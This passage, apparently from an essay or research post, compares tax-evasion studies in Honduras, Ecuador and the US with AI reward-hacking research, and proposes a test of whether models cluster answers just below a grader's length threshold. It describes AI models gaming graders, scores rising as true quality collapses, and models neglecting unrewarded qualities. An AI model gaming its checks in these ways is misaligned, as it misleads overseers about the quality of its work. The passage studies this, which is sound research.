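| A crude signal penalises honest work | Low-margin firms in Honduras | Checkers that reject correct answers (Tao and colleagues) |
| Gamers stay just below the limit where a check begins | Revenue in Honduras and invoices in Ecuador | No match found |
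| The people overseen get the rules changed | The US tax on accounting income | No match found |
| Nine graders are worth about two independent ones | No match found | Kohli |
| The score rises while true quality collapses | No match found | Rentschler and Roberts |
| Gaming leads to other misconduct | No match found | Golechha and colleagues, with inconsistent results |

The first match is weaker than it looks, because profit and turnover are different quantities, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were all meant to measure the same thing.

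In the second match, the outcome is similar but the cause differs. Ecuadorian companies were protecting a plausible profit margin, while the medical model neglected qualities that did not increase its reward. The tax study also measured how much of the correction companies offset. The AI experiments have no comparable measure of how much new gaming appears when an overseer blocks the old kind.

A developer could easily test whether models also stay just below a limit. The developer could have a second grader check only answers longer than 500 words, then see whether unusually many answers stop just short of that length. If the cluster moved when the developer raised the limit to 700 words, the limit would be the likely cause, as with the revenue threshold in Honduras. The developer could also compare the model directly with a copy trained without the second grader, a comparison tax researchers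 rarely get.
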